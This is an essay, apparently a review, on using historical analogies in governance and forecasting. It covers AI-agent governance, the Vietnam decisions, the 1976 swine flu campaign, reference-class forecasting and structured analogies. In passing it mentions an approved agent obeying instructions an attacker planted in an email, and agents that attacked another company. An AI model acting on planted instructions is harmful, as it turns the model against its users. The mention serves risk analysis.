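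*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that courts and platforms are governing agents with rules made for scrapers, programs that collect web pages in bulk. Scrapers mostly did things no human user could do, whereas a user can limit an agent to what the user is entitled to do. The paper concludes that platforms should normally admit agents that have a user's authority and identify themselves, and restrict them only to prevent concrete harms.

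*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) defines the right more narrowly. The user must be able to withdraw it, and the agent cannot exceed the user's own permissions. The agent acts as the user's representative, not as a new account holder. The right concerns only how someone uses an account and gives them no new privileges.

They then compare three arrangements in an economic model. If platforms control access, they can shut an agent out after its user and developer have invested in it, so both invest less. If users control access, developers spend too little on safety, because some of the harm falls on other people. Under the third arrangement, "certified delegation", an agent that meets requirements for security, record-keeping and rates of use gets protected access, and the platform may refuse all others. Their simulations favour certification, but they used illustrative figures rather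 than estimates from a real dispute.

The delegation analogy explains well where an agent's authority comes from. It is weaker as a safety rule, because users are often allowed to do far more than they sensibly would. A user who is able to forward every message in an account to a stranger wouldn't do so, but a malfunctioning agent might. Certification addresses this by testing the agent itself, whereas people do not usually test a friend before asking them to collect a parcel.

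### Nuclear technology

The nuclear analogy suggests much stricter governance, such as restricting the necessary materials, inspecting facilities and creating an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It captures the possibility of catastrophe, the mix of civilian and military uses, and the rivalry between states. It applies mainly to the most capable AI models, and is little help to a company with an agent that books travel.

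*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" emphasise its limits, because software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies lead AI development, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Some researchers would control advanced chips instead, since these are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. But chips emit no radiation for inspectors to detect, and releasing a trained model creates a risk of spread that has no direct nuclear parallel.

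The work on domestic safety is more optimistic and closer to the concerns of companies that build or run agents. Nuclear regulators can require an operator to show that risks stay below a set threshold, and some researchers would extend this principle to AI developers. Others recommend systems for reporting accidents and near misses, modelled on those in nuclear power and aviation.

Hatz's main finding is that the analogy can be useful even if the technologies aren't closely similar. It can supply concepts. Nuclear deterrence, for example, inspired "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", the idea that rival states could deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to attack AI infrastructure. It can supply warnings, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union rejected because it seemed to preserve America's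 lead. It can also widen the options that people take seriously, since governments once discussed giving up national control of a decisive weapon.

This is convincing for concepts and options, which don't involve predictions, but less so for warnings that do. Anyone who cites the Baruch Plan to argue that rivals will reject a similar plan for AI is predicting that the same cause, fear of permanent disadvantage, will operate again. That seems plausible, but it needs the causal test like any other analogy. Hatz also left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, so the sample leans towards authors who found it worth using. The review shows how researchers use nuclear history, but not how often this leads to good policy.

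Hatz's distinction also applies to cloud computing. A security chief can borrow the term "shadow IT", or take a warning from the Snowflake breaches, without believing that agents will behave like cloud accounts.

### Choosing a precedent by its traits

In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compares four technologies whose governance people had already proposed as a model for AI, and asks which traits made each form of governance work or fail.

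| Technology | Dangerous to safety or security? | Both civilian and military uses? | Hard for newcomers to develop? | Physical parts that authorities can control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption products | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

American export controls on encryption are the cautionary case. For about two decades the government classed encryption products as munitions and restricted exports of the strong ones. Determined users obtained strong encryption anyway, American software companies lost business to foreign rivals, and the weakened versions allowed for export left security flaws that lasted for years.

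Governance of genetic engineering has both succeeded and failed. In the 1970s biologists voluntarily paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and in 1975 they agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference in California. The pause held because a fairly small community of researchers shared a view of the risks. By 2018 many more interests were involved and there was less agreement on the ethics. That year a Chinese scientist announced that he had violated Chinese regulations by editing the genomes of embryos, and that the first babies with edited genomes had been born.

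Vermeer then matches precedents to the kinds of AI that might emerge. Nuclear governance could suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on physical assets that authorities can monitor. The internet's model, in which private bodies set standards by consensus, could suit AI that poses little risk. For AI that is dangerous but cheap to develop, Vermeer prefers the example of genetic engineering and warns against repeating the mistakes made with encryption.

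Vermeer was writing about generative AI in general, and agents do not fit neatly into one of these futures. Governments can try to track the large amount of specialised hardware needed to train a leading model, but they cannot track the few dozen lines of code that may be enough to build an agent on top of an existing model. The nuclear precedent could therefore be useful for governing models but not the agents that run on them.

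The four cases were chosen because people were already citing them, so they cannot provide a base rate, and none concerns a company adopting a product. The method's strength is that each recommendation depends on a trait that someone can check.

### Replacing one analogy with another

Defenders of the software comparison can reply that their critics are replacing one analogy with another. Matthijs Maas's review of AI metaphors for the Institute for Law & AI suggests that this is hard to avoid. Its 55 entries include "agent", which draws attention to goals, incentives and principal-agent problems, and "IT technology", which points towards procurement and product safety. Even definitions that seem neutral can influence policy. The review cites research finding that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often define it by its resemblance to human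 performance, which may draw their attention to future threats.

The choice of metaphor can decide a legal case. If American courts treat a chatbot as a kind of search engine, its maker may have some protection from liability for unlawful statements, but the maker may have none if they treat the chatbot as the author of its answers. The review recommends asking which features a comparison highlights, which it hides, and what other comparison someone could have chosen, rather than looking for one correct metaphor.

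Those questions apply to the critics too. Maguire rejects the cloud comparison but supports his advice with one to the dot-com boom. Attackers then broke into company websites because nobody was responsible for security, and employees left with web addresses registered in their own names. Easy tools and unclear ownership caused these problems. Both are present again with agents, so the analogy supports assigning owners. It doesn't help with agents that misbehave even when their owner is diligent.

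*AI is Not Normal Technology* uses chess to dispute Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people working with AI will remain ahead of AI alone. After Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov maintained for years that a person and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone. By about 2013, according to the essay, the human partner had become useless. But chess has fixed rules, complete information and an undisputed result, which allow a program to improve by playing against itself. Some office work has comparable feedback but much of it doesn't, so the analogy is stronger for tasks whose results a computer can check.

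Parra-Orlandoni and her co-authors, who named the analogy trap, model their fourth actor, AI systems, on states and enterprises, and base their remedy on federalism and the separation of powers. Those arrangements restrain governments partly because officials in each branch want to protect its authority and can lose their posts. It is unsettled whether AI systems have such motives, as people, companies and governments do. The constitutional analogy therefore better supports having those three check AI systems than relying on AI systems to check them in return.

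## What studies of foreign policy found about reasoning from past cases

Companies seldom record how they chose a comparison, so an outsider can't tell whether the cloud precedent shaped a firm's rules for agents or only helped someone persuade others to accept them. Governments do keep such records and release them decades later. Political scientists have used these minutes and secret memos to study how people reason from past cases in high-stakes decisions, mostly American decisions about war. Going to war is very different from buying software, but the inference from past cases has the same form. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* argues that it also has the same weaknesses, whether someone is picking a restaurant for a date or deciding to invade Iraq.

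### The Korean comparison in 1965

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examined why the United States went to war in Vietnam the way it did. By early 1965 the government of South Vietnam was losing to the Viet Cong, communist insurgents backed by North Vietnam. Many of President Lyndon Johnson's advisers compared this with the Korean War. In June 1950 communist North Korea had invaded the South, and an American-led United Nations force had driven the invaders back. When that force advanced towards the Chinese border, China sent in its army. An armistice in 1953 left South Korea independent and non-communist.

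Khong argues that a historical analogy helps a decision-maker with six tasks. Officials who saw Vietnam as another Korea reached these answers:

1. **Defining the situation.** North Vietnam was attacking a separate country, so this was no civil war.
2. **Assessing the stakes.** If South Vietnam fell, communist powers would try the same thing elsewhere.
3. **Finding a remedy.** The United States should send its own forces.
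4. **Predicting success.** Those forces would probably save South Vietnam, as they had saved South Korea.
5. **Judging what is right.** Defending the victim of an attack is just.
6. **Seeing the dangers.** China might enter the war if the United States pressed the North too hard.

An official who accepted the first answer could easily absorb the other five without arguing for them.

The warning about China matters most to Khong's explanation. A general wish to contain communism explains why Johnson intervened, but not why he chose the plan he did, since several others would also have served that purpose. The military chiefs wanted to bomb the North heavily and suddenly. Johnson chose gradual bombing, and in July 1965 he sent many more ground troops but kept them out of North Vietnam. Khong thinks the memory of China's attack in 1950 explains this restraint.

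The Munich analogy mainly made the stakes in Vietnam seem higher. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in the hope of avoiding war, but war came anyway. At a White House meeting on 21 July 1965, Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, said that staying out of Vietnam carried a greater risk of a third world war than going in, and compared hesitation there with "our own indolence at Munich".

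George Ball, the second-ranking official in the State Department, preferred to compare the American war in Vietnam with France's defeat there. France had fought the communist-led Viet Minh for more than seven years before its garrison at Dien Bien Phu surrendered in May 1954. In 1961 Ball warned President Kennedy that the United States would have 300,000 men in Vietnam within five years, and Kennedy told him he was crazy. The United States had about 385,000 men there by the end of 1966.

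Ball also attacked the Korean comparison. On 5 October 1964 he sent a long memo to the secretaries of state and defence and to McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, it set out four options: carrying on as before, taking over the war, bombing the North, or working for a political settlement. It also listed five differences between Korea and Vietnam. The United Nations had authorised the defence of South Korea, while American forces were in South Vietnam at its government's request. Other countries had sent tens of thousands of troops to Korea and almost none to Vietnam. South Korea had a stable government in 1950, while South Vietnam's kept falling. The South Koreans were fresh when their war began, but the Vietnamese had been fighting for nearly twenty years. North Korea had sent about 100,000 men over a recognised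 border, whereas the Viet Cong were insurgents with a good deal of local support.

Most of these differences bear on why American help had worked in Korea. South Korea had a government that could hold the country together and an enemy that came from one direction, so American firepower had a front line to defend. That firepower was much less effective in Vietnam against guerrillas who lived among villagers. American Diplomacy's *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) draws the same contrast, arguing that the major communist powers directed the Korean conflict while Vietnam's had local roots. By the causal test, then, Ball had the stronger argument about whether intervention would succeed.

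Ball's colleagues did not really answer him. Later that month William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and the State Department official responsible for the region, circulated a 42-page paper that, according to the Office of the Historian, did not try to answer all of Ball's arguments. Johnson did not read Ball's memo until early 1965.

### A careful list of differences that misled

McGeorge Bundy examined the French comparison with some care. His 1965 memo to Johnson, *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965*, compared the two countries' politics and military positions and concluded that the cases were "not fundamentally analogous". Bundy described France as a colonial power trying to restore its rule, with a divided public and unstable governments at home. The United States, he argued, was helping a people who had asked for help, and a poll that week had found that 62% of Americans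 approved of Johnson's handling of the crisis.

These differences were real, but Bundy's conclusion was wrong. He was comparing France at the end of a long war with the United States near the start of one. French opinion had turned after years of casualties and little progress against an opponent willing to outlast the French. His memo gave no reason why American opinion would hold up under the same strain, and by August 1968 a majority of Americans in a Gallup poll said that sending troops had been a mistake.

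The memo's military figures were no more reassuring. It listed about 470,000 men for France and its local allies against 350,000, and 320,000 Americans and South Vietnamese against at most 194,000. But the second comparison left out North Vietnam's regular army of more than 300,000, which the memo placed "in the background". With that army included, the communist side outnumbered its opponents, as it had not against the French. Bundy could fairly have replied that the United States had many more men to send. It did send them, reaching more than 540,000 in 1969, but did not win.

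The next day, Ball sent the White House his own advice, *A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam* (Ball, 1965), which urged Johnson to limit the American commitment and seek a settlement, because nobody could promise victory however many troops the United States sent. Johnson expanded the commitment instead.

Ball drew on Korea as well as France. In the July meetings, he showed Johnson a chart of how public support for the Korean War had moved as casualties rose. NYSEAN's *Americanizing The Vietnam War*, a teaching case on these decisions, asks students to explain why Washington had so many contradictory "lessons of Korea". Part of the reason is that officials were using Korea to answer different questions. Korea was a poor guide to whether American troops would succeed in Vietnam but a good guide to how voters would react to a long war.

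It may also have been a sound guide to China. From 1965 China sent North Vietnam some 320,000 engineering, anti-aircraft and other support troops over several years, and it signalled that it would fight if Americans invaded the North, so Johnson's restraint looks sensible. South Vietnam finally fell in 1975 to a conventional invasion with tanks, which was closer to Korea than anything Ball had described in 1964. The same comparison was thus a good guide on one question and a very bad one on another, and the officials who relied on it did not habitually separate the two.

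### Why people pick the wrong case and keep it

Khong attributes the failure to psychology. People understand new events by fitting them to ones they already know, and they pick those past events by surface similarities. Korea and Vietnam, for example, were both Asian countries that the great powers had divided into a communist north and a non-communist south. Once people have made a comparison, they interpret unclear evidence to fit it and keep it despite contrary evidence.

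Laboratory research suggests that irrelevant reminders of a past war can affect how people think a country should respond to a new crisis. In 1981 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich gave students an invented crisis in which a large country threatened a small one. Some versions contained reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars and a briefing in "Winston Churchill Hall". Others contained reminders of the Vietnam War, such as refugees in small boats and a briefing in "Dean Rusk Hall", named after Johnson's secretary of state. The details had no bearing on what to do, yet students who read the Second World War versions favoured stronger intervention.

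People also overlook cases that would help them. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked volunteers how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also kill healthy tissue. The solution is to send several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. About one volunteer in ten found it unaided. About three in ten found it right after reading about a general who split an army along several roads to take a fortress, and about three quarters did when the experimenters hinted that the story might help. Many volunteers missed the connection because the two problems look different on the surface.

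These were short exercises with students, whereas Johnson's advisers had months, staff and a colleague telling them they were wrong, so it is harder to show that the same mechanism kept them relying on the Korea analogy. The neglect of Ball's memo fits Khong's account, but officials could also have neglected it because they had already decided on war for other reasons and did not want to reopen the matter.

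Robert Jervis, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), found that people draw on events they lived through themselves, events from early in their adult lives, and events that had large consequences for them or their country. The last war is especially influential. Dean Rusk fits the pattern, since he was the State Department official in charge of Far Eastern affairs when the Korean War began. People who know only a few cases are more likely to lean too heavily on one of them. These influences have little to do with whether the past event resembles the present in the ways that matter. Jervis's broader complaint was that "People pay more attention to what has happened than to why it happened."

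The historian Ernest May had reached a similar verdict in *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973). He argued that policymakers often act on beliefs about the lessons of history, and that they usually take the first analogy that comes to mind without looking for others or asking how it might mislead them. One of his cases is President Truman's decision to defend South Korea, which American military planners had judged to have little strategic value. When the invasion came, Truman thought of Manchuria, Ethiopia and Austria, where democracies had let aggressors go unpunished in the 1930s, and he reversed that judgement within days. Many people think Truman was right, but May was concerned that officials had set aside a considered assessment without examining the comparison that replaced it.

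Most of the technology executives who now make decisions about agents built their careers during the move to the cloud. By Jervis's account, they would compare agents to that move whether or not it was the best precedent, so the comparison's popularity among them is weak evidence that it fits.

### Neustadt and May's procedure, and the swine flu of 1976

May also believed that officials could learn to use history better. He taught a course for officials at Harvard with the political scientist Richard Neustadt, and their book *Thinking in Time* (1986) sets out the method. Before comparing anything, decision-makers sort what they believe about the present situation into what is known, what is unclear and what is presumed. Then they list the similarities and differences between the present and each past case that people are citing. The sorting comes first because people tend to fill gaps in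 their knowledge with analogies, and they won't notice this if they haven't marked the gaps.

One of their main examples was a public health decision that Neustadt had already investigated for the American government in *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978). Early in 1976 an influenza outbreak struck army recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one soldier died. Laboratories found that some of the men had caught a virus resembling the one scientists then believed had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 20 million people worldwide, including half a million in the United States. In March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

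Sorted by the method, what officials had in front of them that month looked roughly like this:

- **Known.** Tests suggested that the virus had infected more than 200 soldiers at the base. Its surface proteins differed from those of the influenza then in circulation, so existing immunity would not help. Nobody under 50 was likely to have antibodies from an earlier infection. Manufacturers needed orders by spring to deliver vaccine by autumn.
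- **Unclear.** Nobody could say whether the virus would spread beyond Fort Dix, how severe it would be if it did, or what rare side effects would appear in a campaign of that size.
- **Presumed.** Leading experts assumed that a pandemic always follows a change of this kind in the virus's surface. Many people also assumed that a virus resembling the one of 1918 would kill like it.

The rule about surface changes relied heavily on only two recent pandemics, in 1957 and 1968, and there was even less evidence for the assumption about severity.

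Listing likenesses and differences would have helped in judging how severe the disease was likely to be. The virus resembled that of 1918, and both had turned up among young soldiers in crowded camps. But all except one of the sick recruits had recovered. Bacterial pneumonia had killed many of the victims in 1918, and by 1976 doctors could treat it with antibiotics. The virus had also not appeared outside the base, although recruits and staff had been coming and going for weeks.

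Officials stated the comparison with more certainty as it moved up the government. Scientists had spoken of a possibility, but the secretary of health told the budget director that, according to projections, the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976", in a note that Neustadt and Fineberg reproduce. The scientists' deliberations had produced no such projection. Before Ford decided, nobody had asked them to estimate the chance of a pandemic. Some later gave estimates for a colleague's academic paper and disliked doing it.

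The pandemic never came. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when the government stopped the campaign because of cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder that causes paralysis. The vaccine led to roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

Sencer and Millar (2006) defend the decision in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, arguing that overreaction is better than underreaction when lives are at stake. Sencer had run the federal Centers for Disease Control and recommended the programme, and Millar had directed it. Their argument has some force, since a small chance of half a million deaths justifies large precautions, and a bad result doesn't prove that the decision was bad. Krause (2006), in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, writes that "the specter of 1918 loomed large" in 1976, which is a fair description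 of a reason for making vaccine quickly.

It was a much weaker reason for injecting everyone, because the government could have made the vaccine, stored it and waited to see whether the virus appeared anywhere else. In March, Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the advisory committee, asked his colleagues what evidence would persuade them to stockpile the vaccine instead. They had no answer ready. Neustadt and May turned this into a general test, which they named Alexander's question: what new facts, by what date, would make you change your mind? In 1976 one good answer would have been a southern-hemisphere winter without an outbreak, which the government had seen by the end of August.

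Bundy's memo on France shows a weakness in their procedure. Bundy listed similarities and differences at length and still went wrong, because he didn't apply the causal test and ask which differences had caused the French defeat.

### Reasoning or justification

The main objection to Khong is that officials choose a policy for other reasons and then look for a precedent to justify it. If so, a better procedure for comparing cases would change only how officials defend their decisions.

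Khong offers two kinds of evidence against the view that officials used analogies only to win support for their decisions. The first is that they also used them in secret meetings and classified memos, away from the public. This is suggestive, but officials also need to persuade one another, and Lodge was plainly doing so when he brought up Munich. The stronger evidence is that the Korean comparison helps explain which form of intervention Johnson chose, including the limits on bombing and the decision not to invade the North. An official who only wanted to justify going to war could have used Korea to support any of the more aggressive plans. Korea was also an odd choice for winning public support, since many Americans remembered it as a bloody stalemate.

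Other causes may also have contributed to Johnson's decision. He wanted to protect his domestic programme from a full-scale war, and he had reasons to fear the Soviet Union that were unrelated to Korea. Khong's evidence makes it likely that the Korean comparison influenced the decision, but it doesn't show by how much.

Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, accepts Khong's six tasks but argues that a seventh, supplying a rationale for an ideology, has become prominent since the attacks of 11 September 2001. President George W. Bush called terrorists "the heirs to fascism", and supporters of invading Iraq likened their critics to the appeasers of 1938. Opponents of the war compared it to Vietnam. Enthusiasts for democracy welcomed the Arab uprisings of 2011 as another 1989, when communist governments fell across eastern Europe. On Mumford's account, people who use analogies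 this way choose them to fit their ideology and don't look for precedents that might change their minds.

Each example is convincing, but together they don't show that the practice has grown. Mumford doesn't count analogies before and after 2001, and he mentions that the British prime minister Anthony Eden used Hitler to justify the Suez war in 1956. Some of his evidence even supports Khong, because it seems to show a leader using a past case to think. At a private meeting the day after the September 11 attacks, Bush complained that everyone was thinking of the Gulf War, which he considered the wrong analogy. He had Vietnam in mind and wanted to prepare the public for a long conflict.

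Experiments suggest that analogies persuade people, which would give politicians good reason to use them as justification. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three surveys with 4,444 American adults in 2023 and 2024. Participants read about a crisis set in 2030 and the president's decision. In the basic design, everyone read the same decision, but some also read the president's defense of it using a historical analogy. A president sending forces against a Chinese invasion of Taiwan might cite Munich, and one blockading a Chinese base in Panama might cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Participants then rated whether the president had chosen the best strategy.

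On average the analogy raised the share who thought so by 7.4 percentage points. It raised belief that the policy would succeed by 7.8 points, and favourable views of the president's qualities, such as competence and knowledge of history, by 14.2 points, the largest effect found. The analogy's effect was broadly similar among Democrats and Republicans.

Two of the analogies had no measurable effect. In a scenario about Iran's nuclear programme, the president cited either the Vietnam War or America's war in the Philippines to explain why he was not trying to overthrow the government. Blair and colleagues suggest that these analogies failed because they were reasons against overthrowing the government and did not directly support the limited strike he had chosen.

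In those comparisons the other group heard no justification, so part of the effect may come from hearing any reason at all. The third survey tested this. Citing Munich persuaded people more than citing a president's "gut" feeling, but the difference between Munich and the advice of government experts was not statistically significant. The published version, *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026), adds that these other justifications affect opinion in much the same way. Earlier studies mostly found weak effects or none. The participants in these surveys were members of the public reading about invented crises, so the figures may not hold for a board of directors.

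The experiments don't settle Khong's dispute with the sceptics. They show that a leader could gain by using an analogy to win support for a policy, but not whether leaders also believe the analogy. For the audience, the more useful result is that an analogy makes the speaker look knowledgeable, whether or not the comparison is sound.

### Famous decisions and no error rate

These books don't show how often reasoning from the past goes wrong, because Khong, May and Jervis mostly chose very important decisions, many of which had ended badly. A historian who sets out to explain the Vietnam War will find mistaken analogies, but officials presumably also use precedents every week to settle minor matters correctly, and historians rarely write about those decisions.

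Analogies have sometimes helped policymakers. *Thinking in Time* opens with the Cuban missile crisis, when some of President Kennedy's advisers wanted a surprise air attack on the Soviet missiles. Others compared that to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, and the comparison helped turn Kennedy towards a naval blockade. Neustadt and May chose this case because they admired the result, so it doesn't help estimate how often analogies work either.

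Jeffrey Record, who has studied how Munich and Vietnam influenced American decisions about force, comes closest to offering an error rate for analogies. Mumford quotes his judgement that leaders have misused the Munich analogy "far more often" than they have used it accurately. That is one scholar's reading of one notorious comparison. Measuring an error rate would require a set of decisions selected before their outcomes were known, with predictions that can be scored, as researchers have done for forecasts made from past cases. The foreign policy studies are better evidence of how analogies mislead than of how often they do.

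### Six judgements in "agents are the new shadow IT"

Khong's tasks can be applied to a comparison security staff often hear, that agents are the new shadow IT. The speaker openly claims only that employees are using agents without permission, but the listener is likely to assume much more.

| Task | What the comparison suggests | What drops out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Define the situation | Staff are breaking the rules on tools | Agents that management bought, or that suppliers added to existing products |
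| Assess the stakes | Leaked data, wasted money, failed audits | Payments, deletions and messages that an agent carries out itself |
| Find a remedy | List every agent and give it an owner | Limits on what a listed agent may do |
| Predict success | Companies got the cloud under control and can do so again | Companies that still can't list what they have in the cloud |
| Judge what is right | Staff mean well, so help them instead of punishing them | Who pays when an agent harms an outsider |
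| See the dangers | A ban will drive use into hiding | An approved agent that obeys instructions an attacker has planted in an email |

Some of these suggestions are good. Canale and Soulis found that people who adopt unapproved tools rarely mean harm, and a ban on agents would probably lead staff to hide their use. But a discussion of whether the comparison is true will usually focus on the first row, where the evidence is strong. Once everyone agrees that staff are using agents without permission, they accept the remaining rows without debate.

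The remedy matters most of these. Because "shadow" describes something hidden, companies naturally respond by finding and listing their agents, and may then feel that the work is nearly done. But an inventory at OpenAI would have included the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The prediction of success is the least secure, as the Snowflake breaches showed.

A second comparison makes these hidden choices easier to see. Suppose someone compares agents to trading programs, with the Flash Crash of 2010 in mind. The systems are now approved ones, the danger is sudden losses that spread before anyone can react, and the obvious remedy is a mechanism that halts activity automatically. Neither comparison is correct for every agent, but a manager who has heard both has to decide what the problem is, rather than accept the definition implied by "shadow IT."

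Neustadt and May's sorting of facts into known, unclear and presumed helps a company decide how to divide money between finding AI agents and restricting them. The company may know that staff are running agents it never approved, but not how many there are or what they can reach. It is usually presuming that the unapproved agents are the dangerous ones. Alexander's question is then what would change the manager's mind, and by when. A reasonable answer might be that the company should move money from finding agents to restricting them if most agent incidents over the next six months involve systems already on its list.

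## How accurate forecasts from past cases are when tested

Daniel Kahneman once belonged to a team of teachers and academics writing a course on decision-making for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. When asked to recall similar teams at the same stage, the team's expert on curriculum development said that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert also rated the current team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the course.

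In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) uses this story to introduce reference-class forecasting. The expert knew the history of the other teams but still wrote down an estimate as hopeful as everyone else's. People planning a project tend to think about its goals, its members and the obstacles they can foresee, and seldom about how similar projects ended. Kahneman and the business professor Dan Lovallo later named this habit the inside view. Insiders can also take the outside view, as the expert eventually did.

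Psychologists have found the same optimism in ordinary tasks. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes an experiment in which psychology students predicted when they would finish their theses. They took 55 days on average, 22 more than predicted, and 70% finished late. Unlike in the studies of foreign policy, researchers had recorded predictions to compare with the outcomes.

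### Reference-class forecasting step by step

Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky set out the method in 1979. A forecaster makes an ordinary estimate, finds the average outcome for similar cases, and moves the estimate towards that average. The more accurate the forecaster's estimates usually are, the smaller the move.

In one example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while similar books sell 4,000 on average. If the editor can pick the better seller of two books 80% of the time, the editor's estimate gets a weight of 0.6 (twice 0.8, minus 1). The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies. If the editor picked the better seller only half the time, the weight would be zero and the corrected forecast would be 4,000.

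Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning scholar, turned this idea into a procedure for construction budgets, and the British government adopted it for large transport projects in 2004. It has three steps:

1. **Choose a class of completed projects.** The class must be large enough for statistics but narrow enough for the projects to be comparable. Flyvbjerg used 172 projects for roads.
2. **Find the distribution of their outcomes.** Among those roads, 40% overran their budgets by no more than 10%, and 80% by no more than 32%.
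3. **Place the new project in that distribution.** Planners who will accept a one-in-five chance of an overrun add 32% to their estimate, so a £100 million road gets a budget of £132 million. If they will accept an even chance, they add 15%.

Planners may use a smaller addition, or uplift, only if they have evidence that they estimate more accurately than the people who ran the earlier projects.

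Flyvbjerg's figures, adjusted for inflation, differ a good deal between types of project:

| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Uplift for an even chance of staying in budget | Uplift for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 20% | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34% | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 45% | 40% | 57% |

In all three rows the average overrun is larger than the uplift for an even chance, probably because a few disastrous projects pull the average up. A forecaster who knew only the average would miss this, which is why the second step calls for the whole distribution.

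### What happened on roads and railways

The first recorded use of the uplifts came in October 2004, when the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the budget for a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added 25% for surprises, for a total of about £320 million. Arup applied the rail uplifts and got £357 million for an even chance of staying in budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. It said both figures were probably too low because the plans were still at an early stage. Edinburgh opened its trams in 2014 on a shortened route that combined parts of two planned lines. They cost £776 million against a budget of £545 million. The change of route rules out a direct comparison with Arup's figures, but Arup was right to expect a higher cost than the promoter did.

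Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016) ran a better test in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects*, using 18 road projects for which the government had kept its early cost estimates. For each project, they calculated uplifts (additions to the estimated cost) from the other 17 and checked whether the project would have stayed within the larger budget. The uplift that should be enough half the time was enough for 9 of the 18 projects, and the one that should be enough 80% of the time was enough for 14, or 78%.

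Those results mean that the stated risks were accurate across the group, but nobody could have used them to tell what a particular road would cost. Actual costs ranged from 52% below the early estimate to 68% above it. With the more cautious uplift, the road that came in furthest below its estimate would have had a budget about three times what it needed. Flyvbjerg also acknowledges in the 2006 article that contractors may spend a generous reserve just because it is there.

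The Hong Kong projects were also unusually comparable. One department built them all, and the researchers excluded roads begun before 1993 because the government changed how it estimated risk that year.

There is less evidence that the method improves budgets in practice. The Hong Kong paper says that British projects have overrun less since the change, but gives no figures. It quotes an official at the Department for Transport who said in 2012 that costs were under control and that the uplifts had become too high. Planners may have learned to estimate more carefully, which would make the old projects a poor guide to new ones. Flyvbjerg also designed the British uplifts, so an independent evaluation would be more convincing.

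There is no comparable test for buildings. Flyvbjerg's 2006 table covers stations and terminals but gives only a range of uplifts, from 4% to 51%, without the probabilities the method requires. The range for IT projects is wider, from 10% to 200%.

A better method also does little to stop people from underestimating costs on purpose. In their 2009 article, Flyvbjerg and his co-authors describe the Sydney Opera House, which cost 102 million Australian dollars after politicians published a budget of 7 million to win approval before an election. Cities competing for railway grants have a similar reason to make their projects look cheap, and companies selling AI agents have a reason to make them look easy to install. Someone other than the promoter therefore has to require the outside view, as the British government did.

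### Eight conflicts and a handful of analogies

Road builders have hundreds of earlier roads to learn from, but someone predicting how an unusual strike or takeover will end may know of only two or three similar cases. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong developed a method for that situation, called structured analogies, and published the first test of it in *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007). Their working paper of the same title (Green and Armstrong, 2004) gives the fullest account and has the same main results.

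Like Ernest May, they suspected that people settle on one convenient case and stop looking. Under their method, an administrator describes the situation, and several experts independently list as many similar cases as they can. The experts note how each case resembles and differs from the new situation, rate its similarity from 0 to 10, and match its outcome to one of the new situation's possible outcomes. The administrator then derives a forecast by a rule fixed in advance, which in this test was to take the outcome of the case each expert had rated most similar.

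Green and Armstrong chose eight real conflicts and disguised them where necessary. In one, members of an artists' union had occupied a gallery to demand money from the government. In another, a country had sent troops to its border and threatened to bomb a neighbour's new dam. The others included a nurses' pay dispute, a possible strike by professional athletes and a hostile bid for a telephone company. Each description was at most two pages long and came with three to six possible outcomes. Experts in conflict and forecasting took part by email, and the researchers discarded eight responses from people who had recognised the real case.

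One expert on the telephone bid listed and rated a bank takeover (8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank takeover's outcome matched "succeeded at, or close to" the original offer price, so under the rule that became the forecast.

Across eight conflicts, experts who simply gave their opinion were right 32% of the time, compared with 28% for random guessing. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time and beat unaided opinion on seven of the eight conflicts.

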